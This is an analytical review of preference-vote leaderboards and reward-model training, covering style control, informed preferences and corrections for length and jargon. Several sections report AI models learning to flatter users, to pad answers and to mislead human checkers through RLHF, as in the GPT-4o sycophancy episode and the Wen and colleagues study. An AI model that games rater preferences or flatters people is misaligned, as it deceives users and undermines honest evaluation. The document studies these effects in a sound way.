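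*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) works around the shortage of votes per person by grouping voters. It reports that votes agree much more within a language than across all languages, and concludes that the apparent noise comes from groups with coherent but conflicting preferences. But differences in taste are only one possible cause of this pattern. A model that writes poor Polish would lose votes from Polish speakers even if people everywhere wanted the same things.

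A single ranking can hide large differences between raters. Suppose a wordy model and a concise one are equally accurate. Among the raters, 60% pick the longer answer four times out of five, and the other 40% pick the shorter one four times out of five. The wordy model gets 56% of the votes, so it ranks first.

| Ranking | Wordy model's lead |
|---|---|
| Raw votes from everyone | 42 points |
| Corrected for length | 0 points |
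| Raters who like long answers | 241 points |
| Raters who like short answers | −241 points |

Some raters like long answers and others like short ones, so neither the raw lead nor the corrected one matches any rater's preferences. Style control uses one weight for length, which is too small for the first group and has the wrong sign for the second. The raw ranking gives the larger group more influence. Differences between users are therefore as strong an objection to a single raw ranking as to a single correction.

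*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the models at the top of a leaderboard so that no large group of users goes unrepresented. For any model left out, the rule limits the share of users who may prefer it to every model in the top group, and the limit falls as the group gets larger. In the example, 40% of the raters favor concise answers, so filling every top place with wordy models would break the rule if the top group were large enough.

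A separate ranking for each user would go further, but it would still reflect that user's mistakes. A rater who confuses length with information would get a personal ranking with long-winded models at the top.

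## The argument for correcting votes towards considered preferences

A rater who confuses length with information doesn't get what she was looking for, and she would probably like to know. The case for correcting votes towards considered preferences starts from her aims rather than the evaluator's:

1. People vote for an answer because they take it to be accurate or useful.
2. Some features give them false beliefs about how accurate or useful it is.
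3. People would withdraw a vote that rested on such a belief.
4. So removing the influence of those features serves the raters' own aims.

On this view, an evaluator who adjusts the scores isn't overruling anyone, because the raters would make the same change if they knew what the evaluator knows. The argument covers only votes that depend on a false belief, so it gives no reason to adjust the vote of someone who knows an answer is padded and likes it anyway.

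### What raters are trying to do

Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that votes alone can't show why people cast them, but other evidence suggests that most people want substance. Prolific had an AI judge score HUMAINE's conversations. Wins by more effective answers that were neither wordier nor more flattering were about 2.5 times as common as wins by less effective answers that were wordier or more flattering.

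Hosking and colleagues tested how well different kinds of error predicted an answer's overall quality score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it far less. But one group gave the overall scores and another looked for errors, so the people giving scores may have cared about accuracy but missed the mistakes.

Some people choose an AI for reasons other than how useful its advice is. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

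Telling these people that the advice was one-sided might not change their minds, since they didn't choose the AI for its advice. They could still have mistaken automatic agreement for understanding. When someone asks about a cake pan or a dose of medicine, it is much safer to assume that they want an accurate answer.

### Learning the outcome

The experiments on assertive wording described earlier show that presentation can give people false beliefs about an answer. There is less evidence on whether they withdraw their approval once they learn the truth.

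In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this. They asked 200 people to shop for a product with a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution. The shop hid the products' features, so people had to ask a chatbot about them before deciding whether to buy. Some used a chatbot whose training rewarded answers that looked good at the end of the conversation. Others used one whose training also took into account what happened after the purchase.

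People rated the chatbot out of 5 after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for the first chatbot and went from 3.69 to 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. The immediate ratings had shown almost no difference between a chatbot that often misled people and one that rarely did.

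This supports the claim that people withdraw approval that rests on a false belief. But Liang and colleagues collected ratings rather than votes between two answers, and they told each person which requirement to look for. A visitor to Arena who asks for help with a wedding speech has no such requirement to check an answer against. Specific information probably mattered too, since the general warnings about flattery that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered ratings only slightly.

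### Informed preferences

Philosophers and economists have long defined what is good for a person as what that person would want with better information. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behavior and may rest on mistakes, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He thought measures of social welfare should use true preferences.

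The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire counts as rational if it survives after a person vividly and repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind. Someone who likes long answers because her teachers rewarded long essays might lose that preference after repeatedly noticing that short answers told her just as much.

The philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

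All these accounts imply that a vote based on a false belief is a poor guide to what is good for the rater. They are less useful for identifying such votes, and a voting site cannot use full information as its standard because nobody has it.

### Choices made under a misunderstanding

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) offer a more practical rule for judging what is better for a person, based on what that person chooses, without assuming hidden true preferences. Roughly, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, neither counts as better.

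However, economists may set a choice aside if the person misunderstood the options, for example by overlooking something or wrongly predicting the consequences. Bernheim and Rangel describe American visitors to Britain who get hurt because they look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their decision to step out doesn't show that they wanted to get hurt.

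Evidence that someone misunderstood a choice has to come from outside the choice itself. Suppose a person chooses one option when both are described aloud, but the other when part of the description is in writing. If an economist learns that the room was dark, which made the writing hard to read, they have good reason to trust the choice based on speech alone. Simpler evidence is often enough, such as the person saying that they missed something or a short test showing that they ignored a crucial fact.

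Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a suspect choice that the same person's better-informed choices contradict. An evaluator who finds an error that the rater overlooked in the winning answer has shown that the vote is suspect. To show that it was a mistake, the evaluator also needs evidence that the rater would have voted differently after seeing the error.

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, and 15 of those 60 voters missed a serious error in A's answer. Giving their votes to B would leave A with 45%. Deleting them would leave A with 45 of 85 votes, or 53%, but this would favor A because it removes comparisons in which A made serious errors. If the 15 voters voted again after seeing the errors and 12 switched to B, A would have 48%. The evaluator would also have to check B's 40 wins for the same problem.

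Some people, such as those with severe dementia, can rarely choose with a clear understanding of their options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that economists could use the choices of similar people who do understand the options. Evaluators do something like this when they ask experts to rejudge users' votes.

### Padding, headings, errors and delays

An evaluator who applies this rule to AI answers has to find out what raters misunderstood. Raters who misjudge a padded answer have probably mistaken repetition for extra content. To check, the evaluator could ask them how many separate points each answer made. If a rater counts ten points in a padded answer that made five, her vote is suspect, but a rater who counts five and still prefers the longer version has not made this mistake.

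If a rater chooses an answer because its headings led her to the right paragraph, the headings probably helped her understand it, and her vote should count in full. Her vote would be suspect only if the headings had made a muddled answer look organized. An evaluator could check for this by asking her to find something in the answer.

The reason to set a vote aside is clearest when the rater chose a confident answer that was wrong, because a fact-check can prove that the rater misjudged it. But this is no reason to penalize confident wording in general, since a rater who trusts a confident answer has not misunderstood it if the answer is right and the model had good grounds for it.

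A vote for a slow answer is suspect if the rater took the wait as a sign of extra thought. Scale AI suspected that its users did this, but did not report asking them. For such uncertain cases, Bernheim and Rangel let economists treat a choice as provisionally suspect and check how much the results change without it. An evaluator could do the same with votes that loading time may have influenced, and look for firmer evidence if the ranking changed a lot.

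The rule therefore doesn't support style control, which removes the whole effect of a style feature. Suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than a rival's, and length has a weight of 0.25 in ordinary votes. That gives the longer answers an advantage of about 43 rating points. If raters who know which passages are repetition still give length a weight of 0.15, about 26 of those points reflect informed preference, and a correction should remove only the other 17. In the earlier notation, the evaluator would replace γz with γ′z, where γ′ is the weight of length in informed votes, instead of setting the term to zero.

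### Whether reflection has a single outcome

Reflection might not lead a rater to one settled choice. The philosopher David Velleman objected to Brandt's test on the grounds that people can picture the same facts in different ways, which can change what they end up wanting. For example, a rater may reject an answer if she first learns that it contains a small error, but might choose it if she first learns that it covers twice as much as the other answer, even though she ends up knowing both facts in either case.

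Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form a preference only when asked for it. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two very similar exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases, or about 20%. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind.

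Another person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a response with no real preference behind it. The scores might also have a simpler explanation, because PRISM often showed people several models' answers together, and the same greeting could look better beside weaker answers. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of 44 inconsistently scored exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so the figure does not mean that over half of all ratings are non-attitudes.

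Unstable preferences are a bigger problem for some corrections than for others. Few people who learned that an answer had confused two cake pans would keep changing their minds about it. But informed raters might change their choice about the Kanye West answer from one day to the next, and an evaluator would then have no considered preference to correct towards. Infante and colleagues' criticism of purified preferences applies most strongly in such cases. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, neither answer would count as better, so the evaluator would have no grounds for correcting the vote.

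Asking a rater which of her two votes should count doesn't necessarily help. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer is only another choice, which may also depend on the circumstances, and that someone could then ask her to make a further choice about that answer. An informed vote is preferable because the rater understood the options when she cast it.

### Informed raters with different needs

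An ideally informed person may also want something that the actual user doesn't. Someone who knew everything about sourdough wouldn't need a beginner's explanation and might prefer a one-line reply. An evaluator who treated that as the beginner's considered preference would favor answers that beginners can't follow.

Railton avoids this by asking what the expert would want for the beginner. An evaluator can avoid it more simply by correcting the beginner's false beliefs about the two answers without trying to turn her into an expert.

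The same problem arises when specialists judge votes on behalf of users. If a pharmacist and a patient choose different answers, the pharmacist may have spotted a dangerous mistake or may just prefer technical language. An evaluator needs to know why they disagree before treating the patient's vote as an error.

### Corrections that nobody has tested on raters

Neither Li and colleagues nor Scale AI reported asking voters whether they would change their choices if they knew more. Without such a test, we can only guess that the correction serves the voters' own aims. An evaluator who dislikes emoji may too readily assume that everyone would dislike them on reflection.

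Leaving the votes uncorrected is a guess too, but evaluators can reduce the guesswork by correcting only for features they know mislead people. There is good evidence that confident wording makes errors harder to notice, and some evidence that people take a delay as a sign of thought. The evidence that headings mislead people is much weaker.

It would be better still to collect considered preferences directly, and evaluators have tried several ways of getting closer to them.

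### Asking about accuracy separately

Raters may overlook errors because the voting page asks only which answer is better. Wu and Aji tested whether more specific questions would help. In their main experiment, the paid workers rated long answers with major factual errors above short correct ones. They also rated them slightly above long answers with grammar mistakes but no factual errors (1025 against 1015), though a ten-point gap is too small to mean much. GPT-4 rated the answers with major factual errors clearly above those with bad grammar (861 against 771). The experts rated the answers with bad grammar far higher (1108 against 892).

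Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The table compares short correct answers with long answers that contained about three minor errors.

| Raters | Question | Short and correct | Long with minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | Which is better overall? | 970 | 1032 |
| Paid workers | Which is more accurate? | 963 | 1036 |
| Experts | Which is better overall? | 1029 | 1024 |
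| Experts | Which is more accurate? | 1040 | 1044 |
| GPT-4 | Which is better overall? | 1096 | 1206 |
| GPT-4 | Which is more accurate? | 1158 | 993 |

GPT-4 ranked the correct answers first when asked about accuracy, but it still rated the longer, flawed answers as more helpful (1248 to 1009). The paid workers rated the flawed answers as more accurate than the correct ones, by a slightly wider margin than in their overall verdicts. They also rated short answers with major errors (955) as nearly as accurate as short correct ones (963). In the version of the paper published in 2025, Wu and Aji again report no significant improvement for the paid workers.

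The comparison between people and GPT-4 isn't quite fair. GPT-4 answered each question in a separate query, while people gave all three verdicts on one page. A person's overall impression could therefore carry over from one verdict to the next, which psychologists call a halo effect.

HUMAINE shows a similar pattern. Prolific ran a factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind several measurements, on people's ratings of the four qualities and the overall winner. A single factor explained 65% of the variance across the five ratings, and Prolific concluded that people mostly record one overall sense of which model they preferred.

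Some of that overlap may be real, because a good grasp of the question often makes an answer both more useful and more trustworthy. Hosking and colleagues found stronger evidence of a halo: their raters reported extra factual errors in answers that were merely off topic. HUMAINE's participants also make some distinctions. In about 41% of votes with a clear winner, the choice depended on only some of the qualities, with ties on the rest. Separate ratings can therefore add information, but an evaluator can't treat someone's accuracy rating as an independent check on their vote.

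Prolific also says it is probably not a coincidence that the 65% matches the 66% of votes its software could predict from the conversations. But there is no reason to expect the two figures to match, because they measure different things. Random guessing would predict half of the votes correctly and explain none of the variance.

### Asking the same people again

The software may fail on the other third of votes because it can't detect people's stable tastes, or because people would choose differently if they voted again. Prolific says it has not yet run the test-retest study needed to find out, in which the same people would judge the same comparisons twice.

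*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small study of this kind, which compared answers that used a person's stored details with answers that did not. Ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when their first preference had been strong, and 59% when it had been slight.

If HUMAINE's voters were equally consistent, choosing the same answer twice 68% of the time, a perfect predictor of their usual choices would be right between 68% and 80% of the time. The upper figure assumes that all choices are equally unsteady. Someone who makes their usual choice 80% of the time will repeat a choice in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. The lower figure assumes that 36% of choices never change and the rest are coin tosses, which also gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68%. Since Prolific's figure was 66%,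 people's inconsistency could explain nearly all of the software's failures if the lower figure is right, but only a little over half if the upper one is. A study of ten people can't narrow this down much.

A rater's votes can be consistent without being considered. A rater who mistakes repetition for content once will probably do so again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking raters for consistency, but acknowledge that this won't detect people who interpret a question in their own way and stick to it.

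Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Excluding the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters were more consistent, but that does not show they were better informed.

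### More time and better information

Extra time may do little by itself. Wu and Aji's workers missed errors despite the compulsory 20-second wait. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggestions from an AI, and those who took longer tended to make more unnecessary corrections. They may have taken longer because they were less sure, so this doesn't show that the extra time made them worse.

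The Berkeley students who checked Arena votes had more time and a search engine, but they were judging answers to other people's questions. Their choices may therefore differ from what the voters would have chosen with the same information.

Telling raters to check facts isn't always enough. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to look things up, but the workers still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Giving people the result of a check is more reliable, as Liang and colleagues did when they told buyers whether the product met the requirement.

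### An adequate experiment

An adequate experiment would use people's own questions, because they know best what they wanted. Specialists who don't know how anyone voted would check both answers and write short notes covering false statements, repeated passages and the cause of any delay. The notes should also mention what each answer does well, so that they don't simply tell people how to vote. Researchers would then assign voters at random to four groups.

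| First vote | Second vote, several days later | What the group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | Without notes | How many votes change anyway |
| Without notes | With notes | How many more people withdraw their votes when informed |
| With notes | None | How people vote when informed from the start |
| With irrelevant notes | None | Whether any extra text makes people read more carefully |

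The group that votes twice without notes is essential because it shows how often votes change without new information. If 32% of its votes changed, as in the study of ten people, a change of 35% after a fact-check would be weak evidence that people had withdrawn their votes because of the fact-check. The group that sees the notes from the start has no earlier vote to stick to.

Researchers would also pad some answers at random, as in the trial described earlier. They could vary the order of the notes to see whether informed people make the same choice whichever fact they read first. If the answers gave practical advice, such as a recipe, researchers could ask people again after they had tried it.

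Each group would need about 1,060 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a model's win rate from 60% to 54%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Arena could easily collect that many votes, but the checking would take longer. At five minutes per pair, specialists would need nearly 90 hours for each group that sees their notes, and difficult medical or legal questions would take more time.

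If length had the same weight in informed votes as in ordinary ones, the experiment would give no reason to correct for it. If the weight fell to zero, a correction towards considered preferences should remove the whole effect of length. A weight in between would be the γ′ needed for a partial correction. The notes would probably also change the models' strengths, because accurate models would gain votes they had lost when raters missed their rivals' errors. Adjusting for length could not restore those votes, so a ranking based directly on the informed votes would be better than a corrected ranking based on ordinary votes.

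## Using votes to train models

Flattery barely affects HUMAINE's ranking, but it could matter a great deal when a developer trains a model on the same votes. Prolific measured a gain of about 20 rating points per standard deviation of flattery, after adjustment for model strength, and a model gains these points only over models that flatter less. Training pushes a model towards whatever raises its predicted votes, however other models behave, so flattery can raise the predicted votes of every developer's model.

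If they all did, every model would flatter more and, as noted earlier, the ranking would not show it. Prolific has not seen such a drift. The correlation between how recently a model joined HUMAINE and how much it flatters is about 0.01, and one company moved its flagship model from among the most flattering to roughly neutral in a single generation. But surface features decide a growing share of votes, up from 6.6% towards 9%. Prolific attributes this to models becoming closer in quality, so that small advantages in tone settle more contests.

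Training can also exaggerate the bonus. A reward model's input is only the prompt and the answer, so it can't adjust for each AI model's strength as Prolific's regression did. Prolific warns that developers who train on pooled votes will optimize for a bonus more than double its real size. That is probably the worst case, since the input includes the whole answer and a reward model can learn to detect some of the answer's quality directly.

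### From votes to trained answers

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *WorldPM*. Developers replace a language model's last layer with one that produces a single number, the reward r. They then fit the model to past votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a reward for each answer instead of a strength for each AI model. The difference between two answers' rewards is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins.

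Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one opens with a compliment, and the answer with the compliment gets 53% of the votes. A reward model that fits these votes exactly gives the compliment a bonus of ln(53/47), or about 0.12.

In other pairs, one answer contains a factual error and the other corrects it. Raters notice the error and choose the correct answer a quarter of the time, and otherwise they split evenly. The correct answer therefore wins 62.5% of the votes, so the bonus for correcting an error is ln(62.5/37.5), or 0.51, more than four times the bonus for a compliment. But suppose only one answer in ten contains an error, while any answer can include a compliment.

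| Change | Gain in reward per changed answer | Share of answers it can improve | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the error | 0.51 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Add a compliment | 0.12 | 100% | 0.12 |

Adding compliments to every answer raises the average reward by more than twice as much as correcting every error. It is also easier to learn, because any language model can already write "Great question", but to correct an error it needs some way of finding the right answer.

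The training method can strengthen the push further. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to

(r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four answers that all contain the same error, and two of them include a compliment. The rewards are 1.00, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.12. The average is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the formula gives −1 to the plain answers and +1 to the ones with compliments. On another question, two correct answers each get a reward of 1.51 and two wrong ones each get 1.00, and the formula again gives +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push towards compliments as strong as the push towards correct answers, although raters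 cared much less about compliments. Real answers differ in many ways at once, which weakens the effect.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the model moves too far from its original behavior. This limits how much training can change the model, but adding a compliment changes only a few words of an answer, so the penalty for it may be small.

A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the model unchanged. It generates N answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. This can amplify a slight rater bias even when the reward model copies the raters perfectly. For example, if raters prefer answers with a compliment by 53% to 47%, and one answer in ten includes a compliment but the answers are otherwise equally good, the best of 16 will include a compliment about 81% of the time.

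*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the reward that models gained in training. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the models' earlier versions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had between three and ten minutes to check each answer to a reading or programming task. After training, the models' answers were more convincing but no more often correct, and people accepted more of the wrong ones.

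### Copying and exaggerating

A reward model that copies people's preferences exactly can still produce a flattering model, as the example shows. Many reward models also have preferences that people don't share. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with the rewritten answers described earlier. To test length, lists and jargon, they used questions from Arena. For flattery, they generated prompts that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

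The researchers compared people's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset. The table shows how often each chose the version with more of the feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | About 90% | About 90% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
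| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |

The reward models matched people on lists and came close on flattery. Most people preferred the shorter version of an answer, but the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. With about 90 pairs per feature, the figures for people have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so gaps of 26 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The result for vagueness is less independent, because Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves.

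The AI judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved differently, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human votes with AI votes to save money could therefore train a model to flatter people more than they want.

These percentages do not show how much weight a reward model or judge gives a feature. A reward model always chooses the answer with the higher score, so even a tiny bonus for flattery would make it choose the flattering version in every otherwise equal pair. The judges' 75% to 85% could come from a fairly weak preference applied consistently. Consistency cannot explain the results for length and jargon, because a faithful copy of people's preferences would usually have chosen the other answer.

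The training data probably explain why the reward models favored jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the original training pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the rewritten pairs. Technical terms in ordinary answers often come with expert knowledge, so an answer that contains them may deserve to win, but the jargon in the rewritten pairs mostly replaced plainer words. The reward models had apparently learned to associate technical terms with good answers, and kept favoring answers with those terms even when the terms added nothing. Style control has the same difficulty when better models use more bold text.

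A reward model that scores answers higher for compliments because people like them at least predicts people's immediate reactions correctly. Scoring jargon higher when most people reject it is a mistake even by that standard, so someone who thinks developers should take votes as they are has no reason to defend it.

More training data may reduce the exaggeration. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. Early in training, a reward model agreed with users in 82% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Choosing the longer answer was an easy rule to learn, and it worked for most of the data. As training continued, accuracy rose on pairs where users preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same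 on the others.

The reward models' choices were more strongly linked to answer length than the users' votes were. With more data and larger models, the link weakened towards the level in the votes, which was still above zero. Training on more votes can therefore make a reward model match the voters more closely, but it gives no reason to expect the voters' own preference for longer answers to disappear.

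An improved reward model can also look worse if developers test it on ordinary votes. Wang and colleagues found that neither larger reward models nor more training data improved predictions of Arena votes. They suspected that Arena's voters still favored long, formatted answers while the reward models had come to give length and formatting less weight. When they added the four features from style control to the predictions, the largest model overtook the middle-sized one. The same adjustment made little difference for ratings from trained annotators. More training data still did not improve the adjusted predictions of Arena votes, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

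### Llama 4 and GPT-4o

Developers can train one version of a model for voters and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The version on Arena had "Experimental" in its name. Arena said, in a statement Willison quotes, that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized.

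Arena's complaint was about disclosure. In its introduction to the site, LMArena says that when testing before release "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". On that view, Meta could have tuned its model for voters as long as it said so and made clear that the result was not the public version. But someone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank would have downloaded a model that voters had not yet tried. The episode shows that Meta considered votes worth optimizing for, but Arena's statement does not explain how Meta tuned the experimental version, so the effect on the accuracy of its answers is unclear.

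The GPT-4o episode affected far more people because it changed the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model praised or agreed with almost anything. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI said that, as well as flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

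The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

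OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Thumbs-up ratings differ from votes on Arena because the user rates one answer without seeing another. They also record immediate liking, a weakness the trial shared. People can enjoy being agreed with in one conversation but find it tiresome or alarming after a week. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account cannot show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

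### Correcting a reward model

Removing a style effect from a reward model is harder than removing it from a ranking. In style control, each AI model's strength is a single number, which cannot vary with the length of each answer. A reward model takes the answer as input, so even if developers added a separate term for length and later dropped it, the rest of the reward could still depend on length.

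Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The altered answer still counted as the loser, so the reward model learned that jargon does not make an answer better. They made 500 to 1,000 altered pairs for each feature.

Reward models trained against length, jargon and vagueness together chose jargon just over 23% of the time, close to people's 20.9%. They chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, closer than before to people's 33.7%. Their scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%.

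The same method may have gone too far with lists and flattery, which the original reward models already favored about as much as people did, or less. When the models were corrected only for lists, they chose lists about 10 percentage points less often, and the share of pairs on which they disagreed with people rose by about 5 points. For flattery, disagreement rose by about 4 points. Both increases could be due to chance, but they are also what one would expect, because every altered example has the feature in the losing answer.

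Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, avoid retraining by editing only the last step of the reward model. That step calculates

r = w·h + b,

where h is a long list of numbers that the model computes from the prompt and answer, w contains a weight for each number, and b is a constant. The method looks for a direction C in these numbers that rises with a feature such as length. It then replaces w with

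w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C.

The setting λ (lambda) controls the strength of the edit, which multiplies the reward for moving in the direction of length by (1 − λ). A λ of 0.5 halves that reward, 1 removes it, and 1.5 turns it into a penalty half as large as the original reward.

For each feature, the method chooses the strength that changes the rewards most without lowering agreement with a set of ordinary preference data by more than 2 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues applied it to a set of Arena votes, it chose a strength of 1.5 for length in one of the five reward models they tested, and that model went from favoring long answers to penalizing them.

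The Arena test contained 1,000 votes. In each, the voter had chosen the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The original reward models agreed with these voters 32.8% of the time on average. After several edits, they agreed 50.8% of the time.

This shows that the edited models favored length less, but it doesn't show that they judged answers better. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, and one that chose at random would score about 50%. Liu and colleagues did not report a matching test on votes for the longer answer. The 2-point limit offers some protection, but it applies to a different dataset, where the balance between useful detail and padding may differ.

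A wider sample could reveal a loss that this test cannot. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in 400. A reward model matches their choice in 85% of the 600 and 33% of the 400, for a total of 642. If an edit raises the 33% to 51%, the model matches 72 more choices. But if the edit also lowers the 85% to less than 73%, the model matches fewer choices overall than before.

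Liu and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained two small language models with GRPO, using one of their reward models before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5, instructed not to reward length or style, then judged the language models' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Model | Reward used in training | Quality out of 10 | Unnecessarily long | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
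| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training Qwen on the original reward made many more of its answers needlessly long and hardly improved their quality. The edited reward avoided most of the extra length, with higher quality for Qwen and about the same quality for Llama, so the edit apparently removed little that the judge considered useful. The differences in sycophancy are only a few answers each. No people judged the results, and an AI judge told to ignore style may still overlook the value of a clear layout or an extra example.

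### Signs of over-correction

A reward model that penalizes length has the opposite problem to one that rewards it. Suppose a model writes four equally accurate answers about a medicine, and two of them leave out a warning about alcohol. If the reward model gives almost no credit for the warning but subtracts a little for every extra word, the shorter answers get the higher reward. GRPO will then make such omissions more common, just as it made compliments more common in the earlier example, and leaving out a warning takes no more skill than adding praise.

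Han's model for investment advice, described earlier, shows how this could happen. After it was trained to give short, plain answers, it gave required warnings much less often. Developers would have to check whether specific content was still there, because they couldn't detect the problem from average length when the training was meant to shorten answers.

Corrections for tone could fail in similar ways. A model trained too strongly against confident wording might express doubt about the boiling point of water. One trained too strongly against agreement might argue with users who are right, or withhold praise from an essay that deserves it.

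Developers could check for over-correction by testing a reward model on two sets of votes, one where people preferred the longer answer and one where they preferred the shorter. If accuracy rises on one set and falls by as much on the other, the correction has replaced one bias with another. The best test votes would come from raters who knew about any errors and repetition in the answers, because ordinary votes for longer answers include some mistakes that a well-corrected model should not reproduce.

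### AutoEval

Reward models have also started to rank AI models directly. Arena launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). AutoEval gives a newly released model a provisional score in less than an hour, before enough people have voted on it.

AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from Arena and has a new model answer the same prompts. A reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that the new model would win. Arena combines these predicted votes with human votes on other models, then calculates the new model's score with its usual ranking method.

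The reward model probably learned from uncorrected votes. Arena says it trained the model on "millions of pairwise comparisons from live votes" to approximate human judgments. It discusses several difficulties, including ties and changes in people's tastes over time, but describes no adjustment for length, formatting or tone before training. It does not explicitly say that the votes were uncorrected.

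Any style control would then come afterwards, as part of the ranking method. That would work well if length had the same weight in the reward model's scores as in human votes. Suppose instead that the weight is 0.25 per standard deviation in human votes and 0.35 in the reward model's scores. If the site estimates the weight mainly from human votes, a new model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would keep an undeserved advantage of about 17 points. It could lose those points once people had voted on its answers.

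Arena's own check found no sign of large errors. Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The rank correlation between the predicted scores and those from human votes was above 0.98, and most predicted scores fell within the human scores' margins of error. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval correctly predicted which one voters preferred in over 90% of cases. But the check only measures agreement with Arena's voters, so a reward model that copied all their mistakes would pass. Arena also does not report whether the prediction errors were larger for models with unusually long or flattering answers.

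Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation with human votes. For a developer choosing among fifty versions of its own model, this would work like best-of-N sampling, but with models instead of answers. The highest-scoring version might be the most accurate or the one that best matches the reward model's preferences.
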